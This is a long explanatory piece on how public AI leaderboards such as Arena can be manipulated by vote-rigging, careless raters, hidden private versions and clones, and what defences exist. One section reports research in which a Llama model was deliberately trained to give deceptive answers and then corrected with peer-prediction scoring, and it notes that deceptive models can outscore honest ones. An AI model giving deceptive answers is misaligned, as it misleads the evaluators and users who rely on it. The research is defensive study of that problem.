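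This test measures how sensitive the ranking is, but no manipulator could carry it out. The researchers saw all the votes before deleting the ones most useful for changing the ranking, and a manipulator can't delete other people's votes or choose which pair comes up. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, found that changing the leader on a dataset of the same size took 5 removals, 3 reversed votes or 9 added votes. They chose the pairs even for the added votes. A similar number of random changes had almost no effect on the overall order.

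The result is still useful because mistakes can do the same damage as manipulation. Tamara Broderick, the senior researcher on the vote-removal study, pointed out in The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* that a rater might have clicked the wrong button. If two such votes decide first place, a buyer has no good reason to prefer the leader to the runner-up.

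How easily a ranking can be changed seems to depend more on how close the leaders are than on anything specific to AI or public voting. Huang, Shen and colleagues could change the top team in a set of 109,892 American professional basketball games by removing 17 of them. MT-bench, a test with 80 carefully written questions and expert judges, was much more stable, and changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. The researchers suggest that the questions and experts may explain this, but MT-bench also compared only six models, which probably left wider gaps between them.

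New models are especially vulnerable to manipulation. In Arena's late November standings, Gemini 4 Carbon led Gemini 4 Argon by seven points on 4,255 votes. If Arena's points work like chess ratings and the other scores stay fixed, roughly 80 to 90 extra losses for Carbon against equally rated models would erase that lead. A manipulator who met Carbon in one of every hundred battles would need roughly 8,000 to 9,000 battles to cast those votes.

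### Identity checks and limits on accounts

Huang, Nasr and colleagues break the cost of an attack into parts that an evaluator can try to raise:

cost = (N / m) × cost per account + N × cost per action + set-up cost

Here N is the number of actions the attack needs, m is the most actions one account may take, and N / m is rounded up. Without defences, a single account is enough and actions are nearly free, so the researchers estimate the total cost at about $440, all of it for set-up.

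Moving the fifth-placed model to first takes 206,000 battles, which would require 2,060 accounts if each were limited to 100 actions. At $1 per account, that would add only $2,060 to the cost of the attack. A limit does little unless accounts are hard to get, so the researchers recommend tying them to an email address, phone number or social media profile. Someone with enough money could still hire real people to vote.

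Most honest raters already have an email address, so signing in takes them little time. But they lose their anonymity, and some may stop asking about their health or their employer. The ranking would then be based on a slightly different mix of questions. A limit on actions also affects the most active honest raters. Huang, Nasr and colleagues mention the median level of use as a possible limit, but this would cut off nearly half of ordinary users at some point.

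A voting rule can also be designed to be false-name-proof, meaning that nobody gains by using fake accounts to vote more than once. Majority voting between two models is strategyproof but not false-name-proof, because a second vote can help your favourite win. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer proved in 2008 that if extra votes take no money or effort, the result of a false-name-proof rule can hardly depend on the votes, provided the rule treats all candidates alike and voting never leaves anyone worse off. The best such rule draws two candidates at random. If every voter prefers the same one, it wins, but if even one voter in millions disagrees, a coin toss decides.

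Conitzer and Liad Wagman found a much better answer for cases where each extra vote costs something. With two candidates, their false-name-proof rule almost always picks the majority's choice when there are many voters. This is a strong argument for identity checks, which don't have to stop every fake account if they make each one expensive enough. The result is weaker when manipulators share the cost, as employees of one company could.

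An evaluator can also make each action more expensive. It could require a CAPTCHA, a small puzzle meant to stop automated voting, before every vote, but honest raters would have to solve it too. It could also ignore votes on prompts that someone has used before. Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate that this would cost a manipulator about $2.20 per action, or about $450,000 for 206,000 battles. That estimate is probably too high, because Min and colleagues found that their attack still worked on prompts they hadn't prepared for. Honest raters would also lose their votes on common questions, which are often the ones a ranking most needs to cover.

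### Looking for suspicious voters

Anomaly detection compares a rater's votes with those of typical raters. In the version that Huang, Nasr and colleagues tested, the evaluator calculates how likely a typical rater would be to cast the same series of votes. It then simulates many honest raters and flags anyone whose votes are less likely than those of 99 per cent of the simulated raters.

By design, this flags about 1 per cent of typical honest raters. If a million such raters voted, it would flag about 10,000 of them, and it would flag a larger share of those with unusual tastes.

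The test works well against careless manipulators, but anyone can avoid it by voting in line with the public ranking in battles that don't matter to them. Min and colleagues found that a manipulator who cast about a fifth of their votes normally gave up less than 15 per cent of the gain, while the detection rate fell to 20 per cent. Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest publishing slightly altered scores, so that a manipulator who copies them stands out. Larger alterations catch more manipulators but make the public ranking less accurate.

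Another approach is to discard unlikely votes without judging the voter. Min and colleagues tested a filter that removed every vote for a model that the scores gave less than a 30 per cent chance of winning. Manipulators who used every battle still gained six or seven places, compared with nine or ten under a much looser filter. The stricter filter also discards many honest votes. If the scores correctly give one model a 75 per cent chance of beating another, it deletes the votes of the quarter of raters who prefer the weaker one. The stronger model then seems to win every time, and any improvement in the weaker one is hard to detect.

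An evaluator can also act against people who look at many battles but rarely vote. Min and colleagues suspended voters after 100 identical responses in a row, counting an abstention as a response, which removed about 80 per cent of the gain from the simplest attack. But most honest users of Arena don't vote on most of their conversations. Under this rule, someone who had used the site for months just to get answers could be unable to vote when they wanted to.

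### Random pairs

The manipulator had to go through 66 battles for every useful vote because models were assigned at random. LMArena's older *Leaderboard Policy* made models more likely to appear if their scores were higher or less certain, while Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* describes the chances as typically uniform, with some adjustments. The older policy gave raters better answers and collected more votes where they were most needed, but it also made leading models easier for a manipulator to find. Under uniform sampling, honest raters spend more time comparing weak models.

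Random pairs offer much less protection against someone who votes strategically in every battle, since votes in battles without the favourite still raised it five or six places. Arena's correction for uneven sampling can also help a manipulator, because it gives extra weight to all votes on rare pairs, including false ones.

### Weights for prompts and for strong models

Fleisig and colleagues suggest sorting prompts into groups and giving each group a fixed share of the score. Adding 10,000 Hungarian prompts would then make the Hungarian result more precise without increasing its share of the score.

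If English had 90,000 votes and Hungarian had 100, giving the two languages equal shares of the score would make each Hungarian vote count 900 times as much as an English one. English speakers would lose most of their influence, and a manipulator would need only a few dozen votes to control half the score. Shares based on how many people use each language would be safer, if the evaluator could measure usage without relying on the same prompts. Fleisig and colleagues also propose a formula that gives diminishing weight to similar prompts and answers, but they haven't tested it.

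One rule, tested mainly as a remedy for inserted copies, gives less weight to wins by low-ranked models. It reduced the largest gain from inserted models from 15 places to 8 but hardly changed the average gain. The Pacific island countries of Kiribati and Nauru offer some real-world evidence for this kind of rule. Kiribati has used the ordinary Borda count in some elections, while Nauru uses a version that gives much less weight to lower places. Studies cited by Fleisig and colleagues found that politicians and voters tried similar tricks in both countries, but with much less success in Nauru. The drawback of such weighting is that raters have less say when they compare models further down the list.

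### Ties where error bars overlap

An evaluator can also treat two models as tied until their error bars no longer overlap. The two GPT-4 previews might then have shared first place, and a few mistaken clicks would have mattered much less. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues required the lower-placed model to lead the higher one by more than the error bars, rather than just pass it, changing the ranking took 13 times as many altered votes on average. Altering no more than 5 per cent of the votes still changed several rankings.

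Ties add no work for honest raters, but their votes take longer to affect the published order. A model that is slightly better may share its place for months. Large numbers of false votes can also defeat the rule, because the fit counts them as genuine and narrows the error bars around the wrong score.

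## Rewarding honest and careful feedback

Most people who distort a public vote on AI answers probably don't mean to. They vote after reading only one answer, or choose whichever looks more thorough, because comparing two long answers properly takes several minutes and earns them nothing. A voting site can collect millions of votes, but a vote is informative only if the rater put some effort into it.

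Random clicking does limited harm to a ranking, but careless raters who share a habit can reverse it. If 70 per cent of raters read carefully and prefer model A to model B 60 per cent of the time, while the other 30 per cent click at random, A still wins 57 per cent of comparisons. If the careless 30 per cent instead always choose the longer answer, and B's answers are always longer, A wins only 42 per cent.

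### Why paying for agreement fails

An evaluator could pay raters to take care, but it would need a way to tell who had. The obvious test is whether a rater agrees with the others. Suppose raters label answers "good" or "bad", 80 per cent of the answers are good, and a rater who reads carefully is right 90 per cent of the time. Two careful raters agree on 82 per cent of answers, because both are right on 81 per cent and both are wrong on 1 per cent. Someone who reads nothing and always says "good" agrees with a careful rater 74 per cent of the time. If each agreement earns a payment, careful reading therefore earns only 8 extra payments per hundred answers. If everybody stops reading and says "good", they agree every time and earn more than honest raters could.

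Paying raters for agreement can also lead them to hide rare failures they find. If 95 per cent of answers are good, a careful rater who thinks an answer is bad is more likely to be mistaken than to have found a real fault. Another careful rater will call the same answer good about 64 per cent of the time, so the first rater earns more by calling it good too.

### When the truth comes out later

An evaluator can sometimes check raters' answers against facts, for example by asking how likely a piece of code is to pass its tests and then running the tests. In such cases, payment should follow a proper scoring rule, under which raters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. A common choice is squared error, where the penalty is the square of the gap between the reported probability and the outcome, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The table shows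 the penalties for a rater who believes the code has a 70 per cent chance of passing.

| Reported chance | Penalty if it passes | Penalty if it fails | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

If a rater believes an outcome has probability p and reports r, the expected squared-error penalty is p(1 − p) + (r − p)². The rater controls only the second term, which is zero when the report is honest. If the penalty were the absolute error instead, it would reward exaggeration, and a rater whose belief was above 50 per cent would do best by reporting 100 per cent.

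Squared error rewards effort as well as honesty. In the example where 80 per cent of answers are good, a rater who reads nothing can report an 80 per cent chance that each answer is good and receive an average penalty of 0.16. A careful rater can report 97 per cent after a good impression and 31 per cent after a bad one, which cuts the average penalty to about 0.075.

### Contests with a single winner

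Proper scoring rules rely on people wanting the best average score. In a contest with one prize, people want to finish first, and misreporting their beliefs can improve their chances. If ten forecasters all believe that an event has a 70 per cent chance and all say so, they tie, and each has a one in ten chance of the prize. If one of them says 75 per cent instead, that forecaster wins outright whenever the event happens, while their expected penalty rises only from 0.21 to 0.2125.

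Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, trace the problem to chance in the outcomes rather than to competition itself. They prove that honest forecasts would be an equilibrium if the organiser could score them against the true probability, under some conditions on how forecasters' errors spread around it. Nobody can observe that probability, so WOMAC (Wisdom of the Most Accurate Crowd) estimates it. The mechanism scores each forecaster against the average forecast of the best of the others, as judged by the outcomes. In the paper's example, an event with a true probability of 5 per cent happens. A forecaster who said 6 per cent would get a penalty of 0.88 in an ordinary contest, but only 0.0004 under WOMAC if the best peers averaged 4 per cent.

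The researchers tested WOMAC on old forecasts from two competitions, one with 1,683 people and 50 questions and the other with 304 people and 58 questions. In both, a person's WOMAC score on some questions predicted their accuracy on other questions better than their ordinary score did, so the method seems better at finding skilled forecasters. Old data can't show how people would behave if WOMAC scores determined the winners, and Srinivasan and colleagues argue that its incentives are good but don't prove it. They think forecasters would gain little by guessing what others will say, because weak forecasters hardly affect the target. That presumably requires hiding the leaders' forecasts until it's too late to copy them.

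In an older alternative, the organiser holds a lottery on each question and gives better forecasts better odds of winning. This makes honesty the best strategy, but it adds so much luck that the organiser needs far more questions to find the best forecaster. WOMAC avoids the lottery but still needs outcomes, so it could rank people who predict test results but not people who say which of two poems they prefer.

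### Using one rater to check another

Peer prediction is a family of payment rules for cases where no correct answer is available. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced it in 2005. They treated each rating as a forecast of what another rater will say and scored that forecast with a proper scoring rule.

In the example with 80 per cent good answers, a careful rater who finds an answer good should expect the next careful rater to call it good 88 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent if the first rater finds it bad. The evaluator therefore treats each "good" as a forecast of an 88 per cent chance that the next rater will say "good", and each "bad" as a forecast of a 35 per cent chance, then scores that forecast against the next rater's label. A rater who expects the others to be careful and honest then gets the highest expected score by being honest, even when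 faults are rare.

Honesty is a Nash equilibrium under this rule, but so is saying "good" to everything. If all raters do that, each one's 88 per cent forecast of a "good" rating always comes true, and the penalty is about 0.015. Careful raters receive a larger average penalty, about 0.138, and also have to read the answers. The evaluator also needs to know in advance how common good answers are and how accurate the raters are.

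The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, does not need that knowledge. Each rater gives an opinion and predicts how the others will answer. Raters earn a bonus if their opinion is more common than predicted. If 30 per cent of raters call an answer condescending and the average prediction (a geometric mean) was 20 per cent, each of them scores the natural logarithm of 30/20, about 0.41. Each of the other raters scores the logarithm of 70/80, about −0.13. This favours honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. A rater who finds the answer condescending will expect the others to underestimate how common that view is, and so expects a bonus for stating it. A separate score rewards accurate predictions.

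Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, object that the serum's guarantee requires the number of raters per item to grow without limit, while most rating jobs have the budget for only a few. A later version works for small groups, but raters earn the most under it by all giving the same answer. Raters must also give a second judgement each time, which is a lot to ask of people who put little effort into the first.

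### The multi-task rule

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule relies on each rater labelling many items. It pays a rater for agreeing with another rater on an item they both labelled, then subtracts how often the two raters' labels match across unrelated items.

Careful raters in the example say "good" 74 per cent of the time. If two of them rate different answers, both say "good" 54.8 per cent of the time and both say "bad" 6.8 per cent of the time, so they agree by chance about 61.5 per cent of the time. When they rate the same answer, they agree 82 per cent of the time. The reward is the difference, about 0.205.

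| Behaviour of the two raters | Agreement on shared items | Agreement on unrelated items | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful and honest | 82% | 61.5% | 0.205 |
| One careful, one always says "good" | 74% | 74% | 0 |
| Both always say "good" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| One careful, one tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| One honest, one reports the opposite of what they saw | 18% | 38.5% | −0.205 |

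Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest rating is a Nash equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives raters a higher payoff. If every item has even a small chance of going to a trusted, competent rater, careful, honest rating is essentially the only equilibrium.

If a rater values the effort of careful reading at 5 cents, the evaluator must pay about 25 cents per point of reward to make it worthwhile. Rewards on single items can be negative, so Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding 1 to each. At 25 cents a point, careful raters then earn about 30 cents per answer and lazy ones 25 cents. Careful rating is more expensive to reward when faults are rare. If raters are right with probability p and a share g of answers are good, the expected reward before the added point is 2(2p − 1)²g(1 − g). (The paper's final formula omits the 2.) If only 1 per cent of answers are bad, this reward drops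 to about 0.013, and the evaluator has to pay 16 times as much per point for the same care.

The rule needs raters to label several similar items, some of which other raters also label. In Arena, each rater writes a prompt and nobody else votes on the two answers. Using the rule there would mean showing people's conversations to strangers or asking everyone to judge some common prompts.

Dasgupta and Ghosh also assume that each item has a true quality for raters to find. On matters of taste, the rule can penalize honest reports. A rater whose taste is the opposite of everyone else's would lose 0.205 per item by reporting honestly and gain 0.205 by reversing their reports.

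### Shortcuts that raters share

Saying "good" to everything earns nothing because it ignores the items. Raters can do better with a shortcut that varies from item to item. If half the answers are long and everyone calls the long ones good, raters agree on every shared item and on half of unrelated ones. They each earn 0.5, more than twice the honest reward, by checking only the length, and they don't need to plan it together. If they do want to collude, they can use any visible feature of the prompt as a code, which is why Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that raters don't know who their partners are.

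*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) proves that this weakness is general. When raters can see cues that take little effort to judge, like length, no rule that uses only their reports, without advance knowledge of how those reports are distributed, can guarantee that careful, honest raters earn the most. The paper's main model assumes that all raters read the cue in exactly the same way. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) highlights that assumption but still considers the criticism potentially very strong, since such cues exist in many real settings. In the length example, hasty raters need to agree on only about 71 per cent of shared items to earn more than careful ones.

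Peer prediction has had mixed results in experiments on people. Gao and colleagues list three studies in which participants reported truthfully and one in which they settled together on uninformative answers.

Gao and colleagues recommend spot checks instead. A trusted expert rates a random sample of the items, and raters earn a bonus for matching the expert on those and a flat payment for the rest. This rule is strategyproof because a rater's pay doesn't depend on what the other raters report. Gao and colleagues also prove that, for all the suitable peer prediction rules they knew of, using peer prediction on the unchecked items increases the number of checks needed. The evaluator needs the extra checks to outweigh the reward raters get for taking the same shortcut.

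Dasgupta and Ghosh dismissed random checks as too wasteful at scale. If an expert who is always right checks one answer in ten, a careful rater matches the expert on 90 per cent of those and someone who always says "good" matches on 80 per cent. Careful reading therefore raises the chance of a bonus on each answer by only one percentage point, so the bonus must be at least $5 to cover 5 cents of effort. Bonuses then cost about 45 cents per answer, plus the expert's time, compared with 30 cents under the multi-task rule. But the multi-task rule's lower cost is only worthwhile if raters have no good shortcut, and with chatbot answers they can nearly always judge by length instead of reading carefully.

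### Raters who copy a language model

A rater can also paste the task into a chatbot and submit its answer. If all raters copy the same model, and it gives the rating "good" as often as a careful person would, they earn 0.385 under the multi-task rule, nearly twice what honest raters earn. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study reporting that up to 40 per cent of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, used language models to cheat at summarising text.

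In their remedy, the evaluator first collects its own labels from a language model, then sorts the items by those labels and applies the multi-task rule within each group. Among the items the model labels good, copiers say "good" almost every time, so they agree as much on unrelated items as on shared ones and earn close to nothing. Careful people still earn a reward if they notice the same faults that the model missed.

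The researchers tested this on 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers, replacing some of the human raters with simulated cheaters who copied GPT-4, answered at random or mostly gave the most common label. Under the new method, a genuine rater outscored a cheater about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 65 to 70 per cent under four other methods. The new method was also steadier, as every other method did worse than chance in the least favourable tenth of the simulated crowds. On three sets of labels for hateful, offensive or toxic comments, it was only slightly better than the ordinary multi-task score.

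These results probably overstate how well the method works. The evaluator's labels came from the same model that the cheaters used, and labels from a different model removed much less of the copied agreement. The method also isn't designed to catch someone who does the work and then blends in the model's opinion. Some genuine raters scored below the average cheater, so withholding pay based on these scores would be unfair to some honest people. Zhang and colleagues expect the gap between models and people to keep shrinking, which would leave careful raters with less to add.

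### Peer prediction between models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to the models themselves, without human raters. Several models answer the same question. A separate model called the expert, usually much smaller, estimates how probable one model's answer is before and after reading another's. If model A's answer raises the estimated probability of model B's from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, A earns the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3. The idea is that a truthful, informative answer helps the expert predict other models' answers, including their mistakes.

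In their main training test, Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly worked less well. Direct judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked at a hundredfold size gap. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert has to rely on what it reads, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more and earns a lower score.

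The results vary a lot with the choice of expert. When a 360-million-parameter expert compared honest and deceptive copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, the honest copy scored higher on 80 per cent of questions. With a 3-billion-parameter expert and 7-billion-parameter models, the honest copy scored higher on only 44 per cent. In another test, the correlation between scores and correctness was weakly positive (0.19) with a half-billion-parameter expert and negative (−0.16) with a 7-billion-parameter one. The researchers advise first testing experts on questions with known answers, which brings back a small amount of spot-checking.

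Deceptive models can also outscore the others if there are enough of them. With four models and a 7-billion-parameter expert, this happened once half the group was deceptive, although it was less of a problem with a much smaller expert. Averaged by subject, scores correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics (0.80), hardly at all in the humanities (0.02), and negatively in general knowledge (−0.56). Peer prediction between models therefore seems least useful for the questions on which evaluators most need the public's judgement.

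### PeerBench's reviewers

*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a platform called PeerBench, where contributors write secret tests for models and reviewers grade the tests. At least three reviewers give each test a whole number from −1 to 2. The test's quality is the average of these grades, with more weight for reviewers with better reputations. A reviewer's reputation is the correlation between their grades and these averages. Reviewers also put down a deposit, which they can lose if they persistently depart from the consensus.

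Unlike simple agreement, correlation gives no credit for approving every test, because identical grades don't correlate with anything. The multi-task rule has much the same effect. But PeerBench shows reviewers the grades that others have already given to the same test, so a later reviewer can build an excellent reputation by repeating them. A reviewer who alone notices a wrong answer key loses reputation for saying so.

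Each reviewer's grade is also part of the average that determines their reputation. If three equally weighted reviewers graded at random, each one's grades would still have a correlation of about 0.58 with the average. Correlation also ignores the level of the grades, so a reviewer who marks every test one point too low lowers the tests' weight without losing reputation. Hiding the grades until all the reviews are in and comparing each reviewer only with the others would fix the first two problems with little effort.

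The rules for contributors reward quantity. A contributor's score is the sum of the quality of all their tests plus bonuses for verified credentials, so ten tests of quality 1 earn more than four of quality 2. The score then affects how much each new test counts towards the models' results:

weight = 0.7 × quality + 0.3 × (contributor's score / 100, up to a maximum of 2)

Negative weights count as zero. A contributor with a score of 200 gets a weight of 0.6 for a test of quality 0, while someone with no score would need a test of quality about 0.86 to get the same weight.

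Wohnig and colleagues present PeerBench as a prototype and ask others to analyse its incentives. They publish each test after retiring it so that anyone can look for errors. An evaluator could then use the errors people find to score the original reviewers, which would reward a reviewer who had noticed a wrong answer key.

### Unpaid volunteers

The PeerBench proposal leaves open how to reward reviewers but suggests money or platform credits. Most public raters get neither. Volunteers on a voting site have no payment to lose by clicking carelessly, so none of these rules gives them a reason to read more closely. They also have no financial reason to guess the majority view, and paying them for agreement could make the data worse by giving them one.

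Even without payments, an evaluator can compute multi-task scores in the background and give less weight to raters whose labels look like noise. This requires enough labels from each person. In the running example, a careful rater would need to label roughly 40 shared items before their average score stood clearly above zero. The paid workers in Zhang and colleagues' data on hateful and toxic comments labelled 73 each on average, but a casual visitor may vote once or twice and never return. If people found out about the weighting, anyone trying to move the ranking could rate common items carefully so that the votes they cared about counted for more.

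Points and public rankings of raters can replace money, but they bring back the problems of a contest with one winner. Mixing in a few items with known answers is safer, because it checks whether raters are careful without requiring them to agree with the majority. However, these extra items use up some of the volunteers' limited patience.

Evaluators can also ask for votes from people who already have a reason to read the responses. Someone who needs a working spreadsheet formula will probably try the one they get, so their vote reflects effort the evaluator didn't have to pay for. But if the first formula works, they may never try the second.

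## Developers who submit many versions of a model

A developer can gain from luck even when every rater reads carefully and votes honestly. Every score contains some chance error, because it depends on who happened to vote and what they asked. If a developer enters several versions of a model and publishes only the highest score, chance will usually have raised that score.

### The best of 27 scores

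Suppose a developer enters 27 equally good versions of a model, and each collects its own votes. If the chance errors in their scores follow a bell curve, the highest score will on average be about two standard errors above the true level, where a standard error is the typical size of a chance error. With ten versions, the average gap is about 1.5 standard errors, and with two it is about 0.6.

Gemini 4 Carbon's score has a 10-point margin of error based on 4,255 votes, which corresponds to a standard error of about 5 points. If 27 copies of the same model were each scored with that standard error, the highest score would be about 10 points too high, which is more than Carbon's seven-point lead. With 1,000 votes per copy, the minimum Arena accepts, the highest score would be about 21 points too high.

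In practice, versions differ in quality, so part of the gain from picking the best is real. If the true scores of the 27 versions typically varied by 10 points and the chance errors by 5, the winner would score about 22 points above the average version. About 18 of those points would be real, and the rest would be luck.

Even without private tests, sorting models by score puts lucky ones near the top, so a leader's score is more likely to be too high than too low. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) traces this idea to studies of oil-lease auctions, where the winner was often the company that had overestimated the oil the most. The paper's correction, RULER, repeatedly re-ranks the models on random samples of the tasks to estimate how much luck contributed to each position.

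Hidden versions are harder to correct for. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) points out that outsiders don't know how many versions a developer tried, so no fixed correction will work. Versions of one model also tend to fail on the same questions, so their errors on a fixed test are correlated and picking the best version inflates the score less. If the correlation were 0.75, the excess for 27 versions would be one standard error instead of two. On a voting site, different raters judge each version on different prompts, so the errors are mostly independent.

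The same paper examined 394 gaps between neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking based on fixed tests. Only three could be distinguished from chance, even before any correction for hidden versions. Hidden testing could have overturned few well-founded leads there, mainly because so few existed.

### Private tests before Llama 4

Private testing means collecting votes on an unreleased model before deciding whether to publish its score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* studied this practice on Arena, using records of 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google in battles they collected in early 2025. Meta's 27 all appeared shortly before the release of Llama 4. The researchers also found 16 from Meta on Arena's ranking for image understanding, for a total of 43. They found no private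 versions from academic labs.

Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, and they began the study after noticing that one of the company's models appeared in few battles. They had an interest in the outcome, but LMArena didn't contest the count of 27 in its reply.

Meta's Maverick reached second place in April 2025 with a version that Meta had tuned to please raters. Users were confused because they didn't find the model as good as its rank, according to the press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. Meta may have gained both by choosing among many versions and by entering one that differed from the version people could download. The researchers couldn't see the scores of Meta's private versions, so they couldn't tell how much Meta gained from choosing among them.

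They ran their own test instead. Without telling Arena, they entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them.

LMArena replied that the error ranges of the two identical copies overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. This is true, but a developer that picks its best score benefits from noise, and here the gap amounted to several places in the ranking. The 38-point gap between the two different versions is slightly more than chance would usually produce, so it probably reflects some real difference.

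### Unequal data and silent removals

A developer that enters more versions also sees more of what raters ask. Cohere's share of prompts rose from 5.9 per cent with one version to 19.4 per cent with three. Arena also showed some developers' models far more often than others. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34 per cent of a day's battles, compared with at most 3.3 per cent for one from Reka, a smaller company.

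OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8 per cent of the Arena data that Cohere's researchers counted, 68 times the combined share of leading academic and non-profit labs. Developers who ran their own models for Arena saw every prompt sent to them, while those who relied on another company's servers often had to ask Arena for a fifth of the data. Developers can train on these prompts, which adds to the advantage.

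LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users better answers. It also put the share of open models at 40.9 per cent, rather than the 8.8 per cent it attributed to the researchers. Most of this disagreement is about the definition of "open". The paper reports that fully open-source models received 8.9 per cent of the data and models with downloadable weights another 29.7 per cent, a total close to LMArena's figure.

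The researchers also found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models, although its code listed only 47 as retired. Counting both listed and unlisted removals, Arena had dropped 80 per cent of proprietary models and nearly 90 per cent of open ones. Early removal can distort scores because prompts change over time. Russian prompts rose from 1 per cent of the total in April 2023 to 15.7 per cent in December 2024. A model that was good at Russian but was removed early would keep a score based mostly on other languages.

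In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, removing one model halfway through changed the final ranking. The researchers chose the win rates, though, and some were extreme. One model beat another 90 per cent of the time on the first kind of task but only 20 per cent on the second.

### LMArena's objections and the rules since

The main dispute is over how much private testing raises a score. The April 2025 text of *The Leaderboard Illusion* puts the gain at about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Both figures come from simulation and depend on how much the versions differ in quality, which the researchers had to assume. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's team objected that the simulation just took the highest of several random draws from a bell curve and that the curve's assumed width determined the result.

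LMArena's simulation of 50 identical versions gave a gain of about 11 points after 3,000 votes. The bell-curve arithmetic used above gives about 14, so LMArena's figure is plausible. Versions that differ would produce a larger gain, and much of that gain would be real. LMArena sees no harm in this and argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

The two sides also disagree about whether the policy was secret. LMArena pointed to rules on unreleased models that LMSYS (2024), the group then running the site, published in March 2024. But LMArena also promised that future rules would explicitly allow every developer to test several versions, which suggests that the old rules were unclear on this.

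By late October 2026, Arena had adopted some of the paper's five recommendations:

| Recommendation | Arena's rule in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score permanently, including private ones | Arena gives private scores only to the developer |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Developers may test several, with no fixed limit |
| Remove equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such rule |
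| Choose pairs that reduce uncertainty in the scores | Public models typically have equal chances, with adjustments |
| List every removed model | Arena keeps a public list of retired models |

Arena also tightened its rules on early listings after the Llama 4 dispute. The developer must confirm that the tested model is the one it will release, and publicly promise to release it within two weeks and keep it available for at least 30 days. If the released model differs from the tested one, Arena removes it from the ranking until it can test the model again.

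### Clones in a fully public ranking

Publishing every score would not remove the incentive to enter copies. Hays, Li and colleagues prove this in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) for a setting that favours the evaluator. In that setting, all entries are public, every rater votes honestly and the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters perfectly. Developers want to have the top model in certain rankings, such as those for all models, open-weight models or cheap models.

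A clone is an identical or nearly identical copy of a model, entered as a separate competitor. Suppose ten developers each enter one model, all equally good. Each has a 10 per cent chance of first place. If one developer enters five copies, it has five of the 14 entries, so its chance rises to 5/14, or 36 per cent. With twenty copies, its chance would be 69 per cent. In general, if one of n equal developers enters k copies and the others enter one model each, that developer wins with probability k / (k + n − 1).

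Adding a clone also shifts the other models' fitted scores, because each now faces a new opponent. A strong clone gives the models it meets, including the original, more losses, while a weak one gives them more wins. These shifts can help or hurt the developer. Hays and colleagues prove that they become small as the number of models and the votes per pair grow. With enough of both, another copy helps the developer whenever the model has a real but uncertain chance of coming first in a ranking that matters to the developer. It doesn't help if the model has no chance of coming first or if the developer is already certain to win.

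Here the developer gains because the number of votes is limited, even though raters share one scale of quality. In the earlier example with models A, B and C, removing C changed the order of A and B because raters disagreed. The developer also does not need to insert models that take wins from its rivals, unlike in the attacks that Fleisig and colleagues simulated.

To estimate the size of the effect, Hays and colleagues treated Arena's scores on 1 January 2026 as the true ones. They made up to five clones of one model at a time and simulated votes, giving each pair of models the average number of votes per pair in that ranking. Some models rose seven or more places with a single clone. The gains were largest in the rankings for coding, expert prompts and multi-turn conversations, where pairs averaged fewer than 30 votes, and much smaller in the main text ranking.

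Tightly grouped scores made cloning more effective. The model in first place had only a 58 per cent chance of beating the model in 20th. The best and worst models gained almost nothing, partly because scores are more spread out at the ends and a leading model can rise only a few places. The simulation assumes no other developer responds. If all developers cloned their models, much of the advantage would presumably cancel out, but the site would have to divide its votes among many more entries.

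### You-Rank-We-Rank

An evaluator could try to detect clones, but a developer can change a copy slightly to disguise it. Hays and colleagues therefore propose You-Rank-We-Rank, a mechanism that removes most of the benefit of clones without identifying them:

1. Each developer submits its models and ranks them from best to worst.
2. Raters vote, and the site fits Bradley-Terry scores as usual.
3. If a model scores higher than one its developer ranked above it, the site lowers its score to match.
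4. The site ranks all models by the corrected scores and uses each developer's own order to settle ties between its models.

Suppose a developer submits three identical copies and the votes produce these scores:

| Copy, in the developer's order | Fitted score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Second | 1,512 | 1,500 |
| Third | 1,490 | 1,490 |

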